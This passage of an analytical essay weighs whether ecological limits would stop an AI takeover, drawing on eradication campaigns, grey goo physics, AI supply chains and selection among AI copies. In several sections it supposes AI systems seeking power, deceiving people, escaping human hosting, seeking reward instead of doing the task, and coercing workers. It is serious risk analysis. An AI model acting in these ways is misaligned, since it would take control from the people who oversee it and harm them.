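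Smallpox is the main exception. It killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, the last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The virus infected only humans, so it had no animal reservoir. Nearly everyone who caught it developed an unmistakable rash and became infectious at about the time they fell ill, so health workers could find cases. The vaccine gave lasting protection and survived tropical heat. With an R0 of 5, about 80 per cent of people had to be immune for the disease to decline by itself, but vaccinators often stopped outbreaks at lower coverage by tracing and vaccinating the people around each case.

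The United States failed to eradicate red fire ants in a campaign that the biologist E. O. Wilson called the "Vietnam of entomology". The ants had reached Alabama from South America by the 1930s, and the federal government began trying to eradicate them in 1957. Aircraft spread insecticides over huge areas, and later a poisoned bait called mirex. The poisons also killed native ants, which compete with fire ants and eat their young queens. A fire ant colony can send out thousands of winged queens a year, so fire ants were often the first to return to the cleared ground, where they now had fewer enemies. The government banned mirex in the late 1970s because it lasted for years and built up in other animals. Fire ants now live across most of the American South.

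Large animals that breed slowly are much easier to destroy. Industrial hunting caused most of the fall in marine mammals' total weight, from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to 40 million now. Most countries stopped commercial hunting of great whales about 40 years ago, yet the Weizmann Institute of Science reports only a very partial recovery. So although humans can choose whether to kill whales, they cannot quickly restore whale populations.

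These cases support the premise that no replicator has achieved total dominance. Even with weapons, poisons and global organisation, humans have not cleared one kind of ant from one country. The cases are less reassuring about control, because people, like whales and unlike ants, are large, breed slowly and are easy to find. People's main protection is that they can plan and organise, and a more capable AI might be better at both.

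### The second species argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, calls the possible loss of human supremacy to more intelligent machines "the gorilla problem". The survival of gorillas now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a page from a group that studies the future of AI, sets out the reasoning in three premises:

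1. Humans dominate other animals, even to the point of driving them extinct, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" surpasses humans in these abilities, humans will no longer control what happens, and most of the future's value will be lost.
3. AI will become that species.

The second premise combines the prediction that a more capable AI would take control with the prediction that the future would then lose much of its value. The first could come true without the second, because the AI might look after people well. Richard Ngo's longer version, *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), addresses this with separate premises about motives. It argues that the AI systems would pursue large-scale goals of their own, and that these would by default conflict with what people want, because human desires are complicated and developers' tools for shaping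 an AI's goals are inadequate.

Intelligence does not bring dominance to animals in general. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any obvious sense. It adds that "cognitive abilities" is a vague term, since a calculator is better than any human at sums. Ngo avoids both problems by comparing humans and AI only on "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control". Elephants cannot do those tasks much better than moths can, and calculators cannot do them at all. But only one species has ever been good at these tasks, so the first premise generalises from a single case.

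### Culture and cooperation

A more serious objection is that humans owe their position to culture rather than individual intelligence. The total weight of humans has increased about eightfold since 1850, far too fast for better brains to explain. People gained fertiliser, vaccines and engines, which no individual could have invented alone. If the objection is right, a single very intelligent AI might be no more dangerous than a very intelligent person stranded on an island.

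People who believe the argument can accept all this. Chimpanzees live near people and do not pick up engineering, so taking part in human culture requires some ability they lack. AI systems already learn from vast amounts of human writing, and many copies could work together and share what they discover. The objection does change what people should watch for, since the danger would come more from groups of AI systems with access to knowledge, tools and one another than from a high score on an intelligence test.

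The disappearance of the Neanderthals is the closest we have to a second case, and it makes the objection less reassuring. Their brains were about as large as ours. Roberts and Stewart attribute our species' survival to its ecological flexibility, which cooperation may have supported, rather than to a dramatic change in cognition. If they are right, a species can be completely displaced by a rival that is better organised but not much cleverer. But their explanation is a hypothesis, and small Neanderthal populations may have been vulnerable anyway.

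### Dependence on other species

Humans depend on crops, pollinating insects and gut bacteria. An AI in control might likewise depend on people and so have a reason to keep them alive.

Human dependence on useful species has protected them from extinction, but it has not given them control. Cattle are among the most abundant large animals on Earth, while the last known aurochs, their wild ancestor, died in Poland in 1627. Dependence can also end, as it did when tractors and cars took over the work of horses and mules in the United States. Their numbers fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Horses survived because people still liked them, but humans could not count on an AI to keep them for that reason unless somebody had succeeded in making it care about them.

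### Motives

Humans descend from animals that competed for food, territory and mates, while developers try to choose the motives of AI systems. A designed system might have no desire to dominate anyone, although selection could still influence the motives of such systems.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, replies that an agent with the wrong objectives would plausibly seek power over humans even without a desire to dominate, because power would help it achieve those objectives. People have destroyed wildlife mostly while pursuing other goals. Farmers who cleared forests wanted fields and usually had nothing against the animals living there.

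This reply rebuts the idea that AI would be safe merely because it did not evolve. It does not show that developers will give AI the wrong objectives, and the history of humans and other animals cannot settle whether they will, because no ape had any influence over what humans would want. Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts also quotes, calls the second species argument "very far from airtight logic" and values it mainly as an aid to intuition.

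The human case shows that control does not require total dominance. Humans make up about a ten-thousandth of life and leave most plant growth to other species, yet they can decide whether elephants and whales survive. The fire ant case shows that this control has limits, but an AI could control people without controlling ants.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, has asked why chimpanzees never flicked "the off switch to humanity", although they had reasons to. He answers that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent AI would do this much better. People have one advantage that chimpanzees lacked, because they can test an AI system, restrict it or decide not to build it. They have to use it before the system is capable enough to plan around them.

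## Physical limits on self-replicating machines

Even an AI that could outmaneuver people would need energy and materials, and so would any machines it built. The most extreme example in this debate is grey goo, hypothetical machines that would turn living matter into copies of themselves. Their physical limits are easier to calculate than those of an AI economy, and some of the limits apply to both.

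### Drexler's image and his later view

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that self-replicating artificial "bacteria" able to eat anything could spread on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He wanted readers who were excited about nanotechnology, the building of products atom by atom, to think about its risks too.

The image became far better known than Drexler intended, and by 2004 he was calling grey goo "an obsolete distraction". In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that a factory the size of a desktop printer could make the same products more simply without copying itself, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator required. He added that physical law does not forbid such a replicator, but that deliberate misuse of the technology is the greater danger.

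Drexler's later argument is about incentives, so it gives little support to the argument from ecology. His argument would not apply to a person or an AI that had a reason to build a self-replicating machine.

### Energy, materials and heat

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, asked how fast self-replicating machines could consume the living world. They would have to consume living things for energy because rock contains too little that they could use. Natural radioactivity in rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while the designs Freitas considered needed at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. The organisms on a square metre of land hold at least ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a day.

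Scarce elements would slow the copying. The designs were 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, but a human body is only 0.2 per cent sulphur, so a machine might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself while it collected enough. Iron shortages similarly limit plankton in parts of the ocean. A machine with a different composition could avoid some of these shortages.

Heat is a tighter limit. Without it, Freitas calculated, the descendants of a single machine that copied itself every 100 seconds could in theory convert the living world in about two hours, if they could spread fast enough. But rearranging molecules releases heat, about 100 million joules for each kilogram of product in the designs he thought most likely. Converting all 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter would release about *E* = 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, which it does faster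 when it is hotter. The shortest possible time is therefore

t = E/(AεσT⁴ − S)

Here *A* is the Earth's surface area, *T* is its temperature, *ε* measures how readily the surface radiates, *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and *S* is the heat arriving from the Sun. If the surface warms by 4 °C, the Earth radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the Sun, roughly 500 times the power people use today. At that rate the conversion takes about 20 months. It would take about four months with a rise of 19 °C, and about two weeks if the surface were hot enough to boil water.

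The heat limit also ends exponential growth early. If the machines had to keep warming to 19 °C, they would reach the limit after converting only 0.001 per cent of living matter. From then on they could convert only a fixed amount each day, so each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before.

These figures depend heavily on efficiency. Drexler had suggested that an ideal process might release a thousandth as much heat, which would make the conversion a thousand times faster at the same temperature. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, and natural photosynthesis is far less efficient.

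### Speed against secrecy

Their heat would reveal fast machines. Freitas thought that satellites would immediately detect a warming of about 4 °C, which would leave many months to respond. Slower machines could avoid this detection, but they would need many years, and people could still find them by sampling soil and water. The machines would also have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of living matter each year to outpace plant regrowth.

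Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined would allow early detection, but in one of them the warning could be short. Airborne machines that ran on sunlight would multiply exponentially until they shaded one another, and by then they would also have blocked the sunlight that plants need. If people first noticed the machines at 1 per cent of the number needed to do this, they would have about three and a half hours left. More sensitive dust monitors could give an earlier warning, but someone would have to install them in advance.

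Detection helps only if defenders can act on it. Freitas recommended constant infrared monitoring from satellites, research into defences, and an immediate moratorium on experiments with machines that could forage and copy themselves. He expected defenders to have the advantage because a complicated machine is easier to break than to build. But he assumed both sides had equally good technology, which might not be true if an AI much more capable than the defenders had designed the machines.

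Energy, heat and scarce materials constrain any replicator, living or not, which supports the premise that some limits are general. These constraints limit how fast replicators can grow and how many there can be, but not what share of the total one replicator can hold.

### Whether cells are already close to the best possible

In 2023, participants in online discussions of AI risk raised a more general objection to grey goo. They argued that cells already work close to the limits of chemistry, so a rival would have to outperform them at self-replication.

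Anything that builds copies of itself from its surroundings has to pick particular molecules out of a mixture and make them react in particular ways. Cells do this with enzymes, which change shape as they grip and release molecules. Their flexibility depends on weak bonds that fail in high heat. Some microbes grow at 100 °C, but by this reasoning none could grow at 200 °C. Enzymes also work best in water, which is common. Tiny metal parts would corrode, and many metals are too scarce in nature for fast growth. Diamond is very strong, but the chemicals needed to make it would destroy anything like an enzyme.

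A machine that met all these requirements would need water, enzymes and a way to make more enzymes. It would in effect be a cell, and it would have to compete with bacteria that natural selection has refined for billions of years. The objection is consistent with some improvement on biology, since chemists have designed ways to capture carbon dioxide that should be more efficient than the one plants use. It is also consistent with the possibility that an AI could take over by other means.

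One reply is that life is a self-copying system that covered a planet, so such systems are clearly possible. Defenders of the objection answer that it is about machines superior to life, and life cannot be an example of those.

Another reply is that a list of difficulties does not prove impossibility. People once offered proofs that heavier-than-air flight could not work. The objection also mostly considers one change to the cell at a time, and several changes together might solve problems that each would create alone. This reply shows that the question is open, but it gives no reason to expect success.

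A more serious weakness is that the objection assumes a newcomer must be better at chemistry than the residents. Mirror bacteria would be worse at using most food, yet they might spread because so little could kill them. An artificial microbe might likewise succeed by escaping viruses and grazers. The chemical argument is therefore good evidence against machines that eat everything in days, but weaker evidence against an artificial organism that spreads slowly and does great harm.

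### What AI systems need today

Current AI systems are much more demanding than bacteria. They need advanced chips, steady electricity, cooling, and people to build and repair the equipment. A shortage of any one of these can limit their growth, just as a shortage of either phosphate or silicate can limit the growth of algae that need both.

One company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of the chips. TSMC makes chips that other firms design, and it earned 75 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world’s chips* (2026). Another research firm's estimate for the previous quarter, in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), is similar. The US government estimated in 2024 that TSMC made more than 90 per cent of the most advanced logic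 chips, which process information. Memory chips, which AI systems also need, come mainly from a few other firms.

TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said in June that customers wanted more than the company could supply (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Chips also need power to run. Chipmakers are paid on delivery, but buyers earn nothing until their data halls have electricity, which comes later (Sean 2026, *TSMC's record October*).

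Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a data centre that uses a gigawatt has to get rid of a gigawatt of heat. Cooling is a serious local problem, but AI is far below the planetary limit that Freitas calculated. Adding 10¹⁶ watts would take about ten million such data centres. For now, factories, power lines and workers limit AI's growth much more tightly.

Some of these dependencies would cause failures sooner than others. Existing chips could keep running for years after chip factories closed, but most data centres would probably lose power within days or weeks if everyone who maintains the power grid stopped work.

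### How soon machines could maintain themselves

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, proposed a milestone called a self-sufficient AI population. Such a population would consist of AI systems and all the mines, factories, power stations and robots needed to sustain them. If every human died suddenly, the systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely. Cotra thought AI might reach this milestone within five years and more likely than not would reach it within ten.

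The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In a debate published as *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), he put the chance that AI would no longer need humans within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it would never happen at 10 or 20 per cent.

Lee's first reason is that human bodies are still more dexterous and durable than robots. A hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is still difficult for robots. A body can also work for decades and heals small injuries, while a prototype robot may need repair after a few days. Cotra replied that humanoid robots are probably held back more by poor control software than by poor hardware. If so, better AI could make many existing robots useful, and factories already produce thousands or tens of thousands a year.

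The size of a machine population depends as much on durability as on production. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would be making about 10 million a year after ten years. If each robot lasted ten years, about 20 million would then be in service. If each lasted only a week, there would be about 200,000, and most of the factories' output would go to replacing worn-out robots.

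Lee also doubts that machines would have the necessary knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their textbooks and equipment remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much depends on unwritten experience. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. More capable systems might also work it out by trial and error, as long as the power stayed on.

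A machine may do 99 per cent of the work at a mine and still need a person nearby for the rest. Such odd jobs exist all over the world, in crawl spaces, in forests and up telephone poles, so Lee thinks AI would need far more than a few thousand people even after extensive automation.

Companies have begun to automate physical work inside data centres. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reported in September 2026 that Meta was testing the robots on tasks such as restarting equipment and making network connections. One worker feared that they could take over 80 per cent of the human workload. Even if that happened, people would still run the mines, chip factories and power stations that supply the data centres.

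AI has recently progressed fastest in software, which supports Cotra's expectations about intelligence more than her timetable for robot hands, motors and mines. But Cotra also sees a route without humanoid robots, in which very capable AI systems might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. The 2023 argument about chemistry would then matter again, because it bears on whether such machines could outdo cells.

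### Whether dependence would protect people

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring dependence on people by how far output would fall if they stopped working. In every major industry, that fall would always have been 100 per cent. She expects AI research to be the first industry in which some output would continue, with chip and power production following later. If that order is right, AI systems could be designing their own successors while still relying on people for electricity.

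During that period, an AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason not to kill everyone. In Scientific American, researchers from the think tank RAND list four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and the ability to carry on without humans.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI already in control would not need to hurry, because it could keep people working until it no longer needed them. The reply is sound if the AI's control would last, and Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Dependence on people may therefore delay extinction without preventing a loss of control.

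It would also protect only the people the AI needed. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems require the work of tens of millions of people. Even 80 million would be about 1 per cent of humanity, though they would need others to feed and care for them.

The workers would have some power because they could refuse to work. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which an AI made all the important decisions and directed people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this could become technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but hoped that people would not put up with it. Refusal would be a serious threat to an AI that needed tens of millions of workers. If it needed only a few thousand, it could rely on coercion or willing helpers. Cotra therefore wants researchers to map the whole supply chain, estimate how many people it still requires, and track that number as it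 falls.

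## How copies of an AI system differ from organisms

An AI system needs electricity and chips much as a bacterium needs food, but this isn't enough to show that AI systems would face the same limits as organisms. Many of the limits also depend on how accurately a replicator copies itself, how it changes, and what it relies on to survive. AI systems differ from organisms in all three respects, and some of these differences weaken the limits while others strengthen them.

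### Exact copying

Cells copy their DNA accurately but not perfectly. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, cites an initial error rate of about one letter in 100,000, which proofreading and repair reduce to at most one in ten billion in complex cells. A human cell copies about six billion pairs of letters when it divides, so it makes at most 0.6 lasting errors per division on average. A population of billions of cells therefore always contains new variants.

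Computers also make copying errors, for example because of faulty hardware or cosmic rays, but they can catch them. A program calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on every part of a file, for both the original and the copy, and discards the copy if the two numbers differ. An AI lineage could make billions of copies this way without producing an accidental variant.

Exact copying weakens the ecological limits. LUCA's descendants became as different as oaks and bacteria because copying errors produced variants for selection to act on. Copies that never vary cannot split into specialists that exclude one another. They also cannot produce parasites like those in Tierra, which began as damaged copies of complete programs. The decay of defences that Koonin and colleagues describe also requires variants.

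Exact copying does not protect against outside parasites, such as a computer virus written by a person. It also prevents a lineage from adapting by natural selection, so somebody has to redesign it when conditions change. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as only marginally Darwinian because the viruses multiply at different rates but no new variants arise.

### Weaknesses that every copy shares

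If one copy of an AI model has a flaw, all the exact copies have it, just as most American maize in 1970 was susceptible to the same blight. A shared flaw can cause widespread failure within hours, as happened with ordinary software in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models the deployed copies of an AI system as a lineage whose members all follow the same policy and face the same situation at the same time. It uses a 2011 model by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo, in which selection favours whatever behaviour makes a population grow fastest in the long run, even if another behaviour does better on average.

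Suppose that in each generation every copy chooses between two actions. Action A is right for all of them in 70 per cent of generations, and action B in the rest. A copy that chooses correctly leaves three copies, and one that chooses wrongly leaves none. If every copy always chooses A, the population grows 2.1-fold per generation on average, but it dies out the first time B is right. Its chance of surviving ten generations is less than 3 per cent. If 70 per cent choose A and 30 per cent choose B, a large population grows 2.1-fold when A is right and shrinks by a tenth when B is right. In the long run it grows by about 63 per cent per generation.

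Identical copies can hedge by acting differently from one another, because a policy they all share can include a random choice. But random choices do not remove a flaw in the model. Shared weaknesses therefore strengthen the ecological limits on a lineage's dominance. A lineage could avoid these weaknesses only by including models that really differ, which would make it less uniform.

### Why copies might diverge anyway

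People change AI systems on purpose. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects companies to give AI agents their own goals, such as designing a car or planning a marketing campaign, and rules, such as not breaking the law. Two copies with the same weights can then behave very differently because they have different instructions, tools and records of past work.

Further training can also make copies differ. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model 60 times from the same starting point. Each run used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, and the model scored its own answers from 0 to 9. Half the runs used one wording of the scoring request and half used another, but even runs with the same wording produced different models. The original model always identified itself correctly, but one of the trained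 models called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Some claimed to have feelings, some sounded like party loyalists, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense.

Zhong calls this experiment mostly a toy project, and it probably exaggerates how far commercial models would diverge. The model judged its own outputs, so no outside standard limited how far the runs diverged. Companies provide such a standard when they train models to pass the same tests.

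Developers can also reverse divergence between copies. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a method in which developers train separate specialists from one model, then train a final model to learn from all of them. Animals that have evolved different skills cannot combine them this way. Whether AI copies stay alike therefore depends mainly on what their owners want, and rival owners have little reason to merge their models.

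### Inheriting what another copy has learned

AI systems pass on what they acquire, which organisms generally do not. For example, a giraffe that stretches its neck does not have calves with longer necks, although the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought something like this happened. *Instrumental succession*, an August 2026 paper, compares the first stage of training a language model to Lamarckian inheritance, because people's learned habits of expression become part of the model's structure. An AI that learns something useful can also pass it to every other copy as a new file.

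Bacteria have a more limited version of this ability. They can pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a proposal that a language model could go further by predicting which abilities it needs to survive and then finding the code for them.

The trade-offs that keep organisms specialised are weaker for copies of an AI system. A copy could load a skill when it needed it and drop it afterwards, as people do with tools. Skills do not simply accumulate, though, because training a network on new material can damage what it learned before, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

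Sharing designs makes it harder for one lineage to stay ahead. Hendrycks expects companies with less capable designs to copy more capable ones. Boudry and Friederich add that when improvements pass freely between lineages, the family tree becomes tangled and natural selection has less effect. A good design might therefore spread almost everywhere while the company that invented it loses its lead.

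### Speed of change

Hendrycks argues that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. A billion generations in 80 years would mean a new one every two and a half seconds. Changing an agent's instructions can be that quick, but training a large model takes much longer. Lambert's example, a model called Beam, took nearly four weeks of initial training on 6,144 chips and another four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500. A lineage that repeated both stages every generation would have six or seven generations a year, about as many as Lenski's bacteria have in a day.

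Counting generations understates how fast AI can change, because one round of training can change a system far more than one mutation changes an organism. This speed weakens any limit that depends on enemies catching up, as crabs eventually did with zebra mussels in the Hudson. But the people who defend computers can also use fast AI, so speed helps a newcomer only if it changes faster than the defenders do.

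### Planning

Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps immediately, whereas engineers can accept a design that performs worse at first because they expect to improve it. Boudry and Friederich point out that technology therefore often advances in large leaps, including complete redesigns, and that this would still be true if AI systems redesigned themselves.

Planning weakens the ecological limits more than any other difference does. An AI that could plan might stockpile chips before it needed them, or keep several different models in case one failed. It could also avoid destroying something it relied on, which *Didinium* could not do when it ate the last *Paramecium* in Gause's tubes. People can also plan against it by looking for dangerous systems before those systems have done any harm, so the advantage depends on which side plans better.

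### Cooperation among copies

Organisms of the same species are usually each other's closest competitors, because they need the same things. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed when selection would nevertheless favour helping a relative:

rb > c

Here *c* is what the helper loses in offspring, *b* is what the relative gains, and *r* measures how closely they are related. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so the relative must gain more than twice what the helper loses. For exact copies *r* is 1, so help can spread whenever the relative gains more than the helper loses. The cells of a human body are nearly identical genetically, and most of them leave no descendants that outlive the body. Cancer begins when mutations make some cells stop cooperating.

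If AI copies cooperated as closely as the cells in a body do, they could divide work without becoming rivals. This would remove competition among descendants, one of the main limits on a successful lineage. Exact copying would also prevent the mutations that lead to something like cancer.

Hamilton's rule describes what selection favours over many generations, and the copies of AI models in use today have not gone through such a process. Copies also have different employers. Two copies of one model may negotiate against each other for a buyer and a seller, and each is supposed to get the better price. Having the same weights makes cooperation easier because each copy can predict what the other will do, but it does not give them the same goal.

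### Reliance on human hosts

AI systems run on computers that people own, power and repair. This strengthens the ecological limits for now, because people can refuse to run a system and switch off the copies they find.

Boudry writes in an essay published on Human Progress that biologists call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped and regained its autonomy. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them roam freely. AI systems that run only on their developer's computers are under tighter control than cats. Models that anyone can download are under looser control, although somebody still has to provide a computer for each copy.

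Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) write in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have already copied themselves without human help in research tests. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public evidence that any system has continued to sustain and copy itself without people hosting it.

Dependence on a host can also become permanent and mutual, as it did with chloroplasts. The biologist Paul Rainey's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology) sets out what it would take for people and AI to become a new kind of evolutionary individual. Combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so that selection acted on each combination as a whole. An AI in such a partnership might spread everywhere people live and never need to escape from them.

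### The case that selection will favour selfish AI

Hendrycks thinks that even if people host every AI system, competition will decide which systems they host. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that some differences affect how well they survive and multiply, and that offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. Many designs exist, some attract more users than others, and developers build on the ones that succeed.

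Hendrycks next argues that selection tends to produce selfishness, meaning that the most influential systems will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it will do better whenever doing so gives an advantage. Companies that insist on the stricter rule lose business to companies that do not. A few careful developers cannot prevent this, because less careful ones will build agents that outcompete theirs.

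Lax agents could become common with only a small advantage. If they started at 1 per cent of the total and multiplied 5 per cent faster per generation than strict ones, they would make up half after about 94 generations. But they would become rarer if fines and lost customers outweighed this advantage. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on buyers and regulators failing to notice the bad behaviour or being unwilling to punish it.

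Hendrycks compares AI with an invasive species. Unlike the snakes on Guam, which spread without anyone wanting them there, selfish AI agents would spread because each buyer found them useful, even if buyers would collectively have been better off without them.

The case also undermines some of the comfort people take from the ecological argument. Hendrycks describes an optimistic scenario in which one trustworthy company's safe design dominates the market, but he considers it highly improbable and finds a scenario with many competing designs more realistic. A world in which no AI lineage ever excluded the others could therefore be more dangerous than one in which a single lineage dominated.

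### Domestication instead of wild evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the three conditions but think this proves little, because dog breeding meets them too. A breeder who never breeds dogs that bite selects for gentleness, however fiercely the dogs compete. Similarly, companies, customers and regulators mostly want obedient, helpful AI systems.

Boudry and Friederich's argument uses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, small accidental changes accumulate and nobody chooses the direction. The more intelligent designers direct the process, the less reason there is to expect the traits that blind selection tends to produce. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could pose a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

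In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels replied that domestication gives false reassurance. They argued that farmers bred animals and plants for traits that did not affect how easy they were to control, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help them deceive people and escape. Imperfect control would also select most strongly for whatever evaded it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises their paper in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

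In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (also published in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*), Boudry argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to escape. Boudry's example is chess computers, which have become far better than any human at chess and are no harder to control. The example is weak because a chess program only chooses chess moves, while developers now select AI systems for the ability to carry out long tasks in the real world, where getting past an obstacle is often part of the job.

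Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also objected that nobody is in charge of breeding AI. People who download a model can modify it, and some will want it to evade filters or attack computers. Boudry replies that medieval farmers and dog owners had no central plan either, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI systems will end up with the same bad trait. A harmful AI bred by a criminal is still carrying out the criminal's wishes. The argument about different tastes holds for traits on which buyers disagree. But nearly all buyers want agents that are cheap and get results, so selection could favor the same unwanted trait across many systems if it came with those qualities.

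The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. The paper treats it as a step towards uncontrolled evolution. Boudry observes that the agents are selected largely by their scores on coding tests that people chose, and that none reproduces in the wild.

Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them, and thinks they would be very hard to eliminate. But he predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He argues that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and that feral systems would have to compete with well-behaved ones. Humans did exterminate many large animals, but he treats this as an exception because those animals had no comparable intelligence on their side. His prediction therefore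 depends on people having AI defenders that are loyal and about as capable as the attackers.

In July, Müller and colleagues responded that breeding could go wrong even while people were in control, because breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, which makes rare failures easy to miss. If a system did something disastrous once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would have a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, while a billion tasks in ordinary use would produce about 1,000 disasters. Müller and colleagues want governments to act before there is certainty. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators need a measurable threshold for when a system's capacity to evolve requires controls.

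Boudry's description fits AI development today better, because people still decide which systems to copy. But they may be selecting for the wrong things. Breeders were in control of bulldogs when they gave them flat faces that make it hard for them to breathe.

### What varied training does to generalists

Selection also takes place inside a single model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes whatever led to high scores more common. *Physics of RL*, a post that presents a toy model of this process, notes its resemblance to the equations for competing replicators. In those equations, if a type makes up a share *p* of the population and has a growth advantage *a*, its share changes at the rate

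dp/dt = ap(1 − p)

A strategy that the model hardly ever tries therefore spreads slowly at first, even if it works very well.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a formal framework for studying such changes on 3 December 2026. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes how to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers worry about one such trait, reward-seeking, in which a model aims at whatever the grader will score highly instead of at the task itself. A comment on *Physics of RL* suggests that training will tend towards reward-seeking if reward-seeking transfers between tasks better than the model can learn each task's own skills.

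More varied training could favour strategies that work across many environments. Suppose a model makes a million attempts, spread evenly over 10 environments. A skill that is useful in only one of them gets 100,000 attempts' worth of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere gets practice from all million attempts in both cases, so the model can end up using it even if a skill specific to each environment would have worked better once fully learned. According to Lambert, developers now train models in about a million environments.

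General strategies aren't necessarily bad. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in many environments, according to another comment on *Physics of RL*. The evidence that training produces reward-seeking is also mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more. On 4 December, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, reported that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model.

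If varied training does favour general strategies, it has almost the opposite effect to the one Rainey and Travisano saw in bacteria, where varied conditions produced specialists. The bacteria at the surface and at the bottom were separate cells, and each could multiply without doing well in the other place. Training adjusts one set of weights to do well everywhere, so there is no separate population in which a specialist could spread. The fact that no organism can do everything is therefore weak evidence against an AI that can do a great many things.

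Specialist models could still survive by being cheaper. A large model may be able to sort invoices, but a small one that does nothing else can cost much less to run. Many large models reduce their running costs by using only part of their network at a time, though they still need enough memory to hold all of it. A general system might also train the small model itself and use it as a tool for sorting invoices.

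## Whether an AI takeover requires filling every niche

A general AI system that used small, cheap models as tools would not need to replace them, just as farmers do not need to replace cattle. It might not need to replace people either. The last premise of the argument from ecology, that a takeover requires total dominance, does not account for this possibility.

### What each outcome would require

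To dominate totally, a single replicator would have to survive everywhere, from deep mud to the inside of a leaf, or destroy whatever lives there. Ecological limits make this difficult, because a replicator that does well in one niche tends to do poorly in another, and copies that vary become competitors and parasites.

Human extinction requires far less than filling every niche. It would remove one of the roughly two million species biologists have named, and everything ecologists say about coexistence could still be true of the rest.

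Even so, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a case for severe harm is not enough to establish extinction. A war, a financial collapse or even an unprecedented global disaster would probably leave survivors, because people live in many places and can adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why rescue and adaptation would fail everywhere. Most epidemics leave some hosts alive for similar reasons. But an AI that wanted everyone dead could search for survivors, which a fungus that kills frogs does not do.

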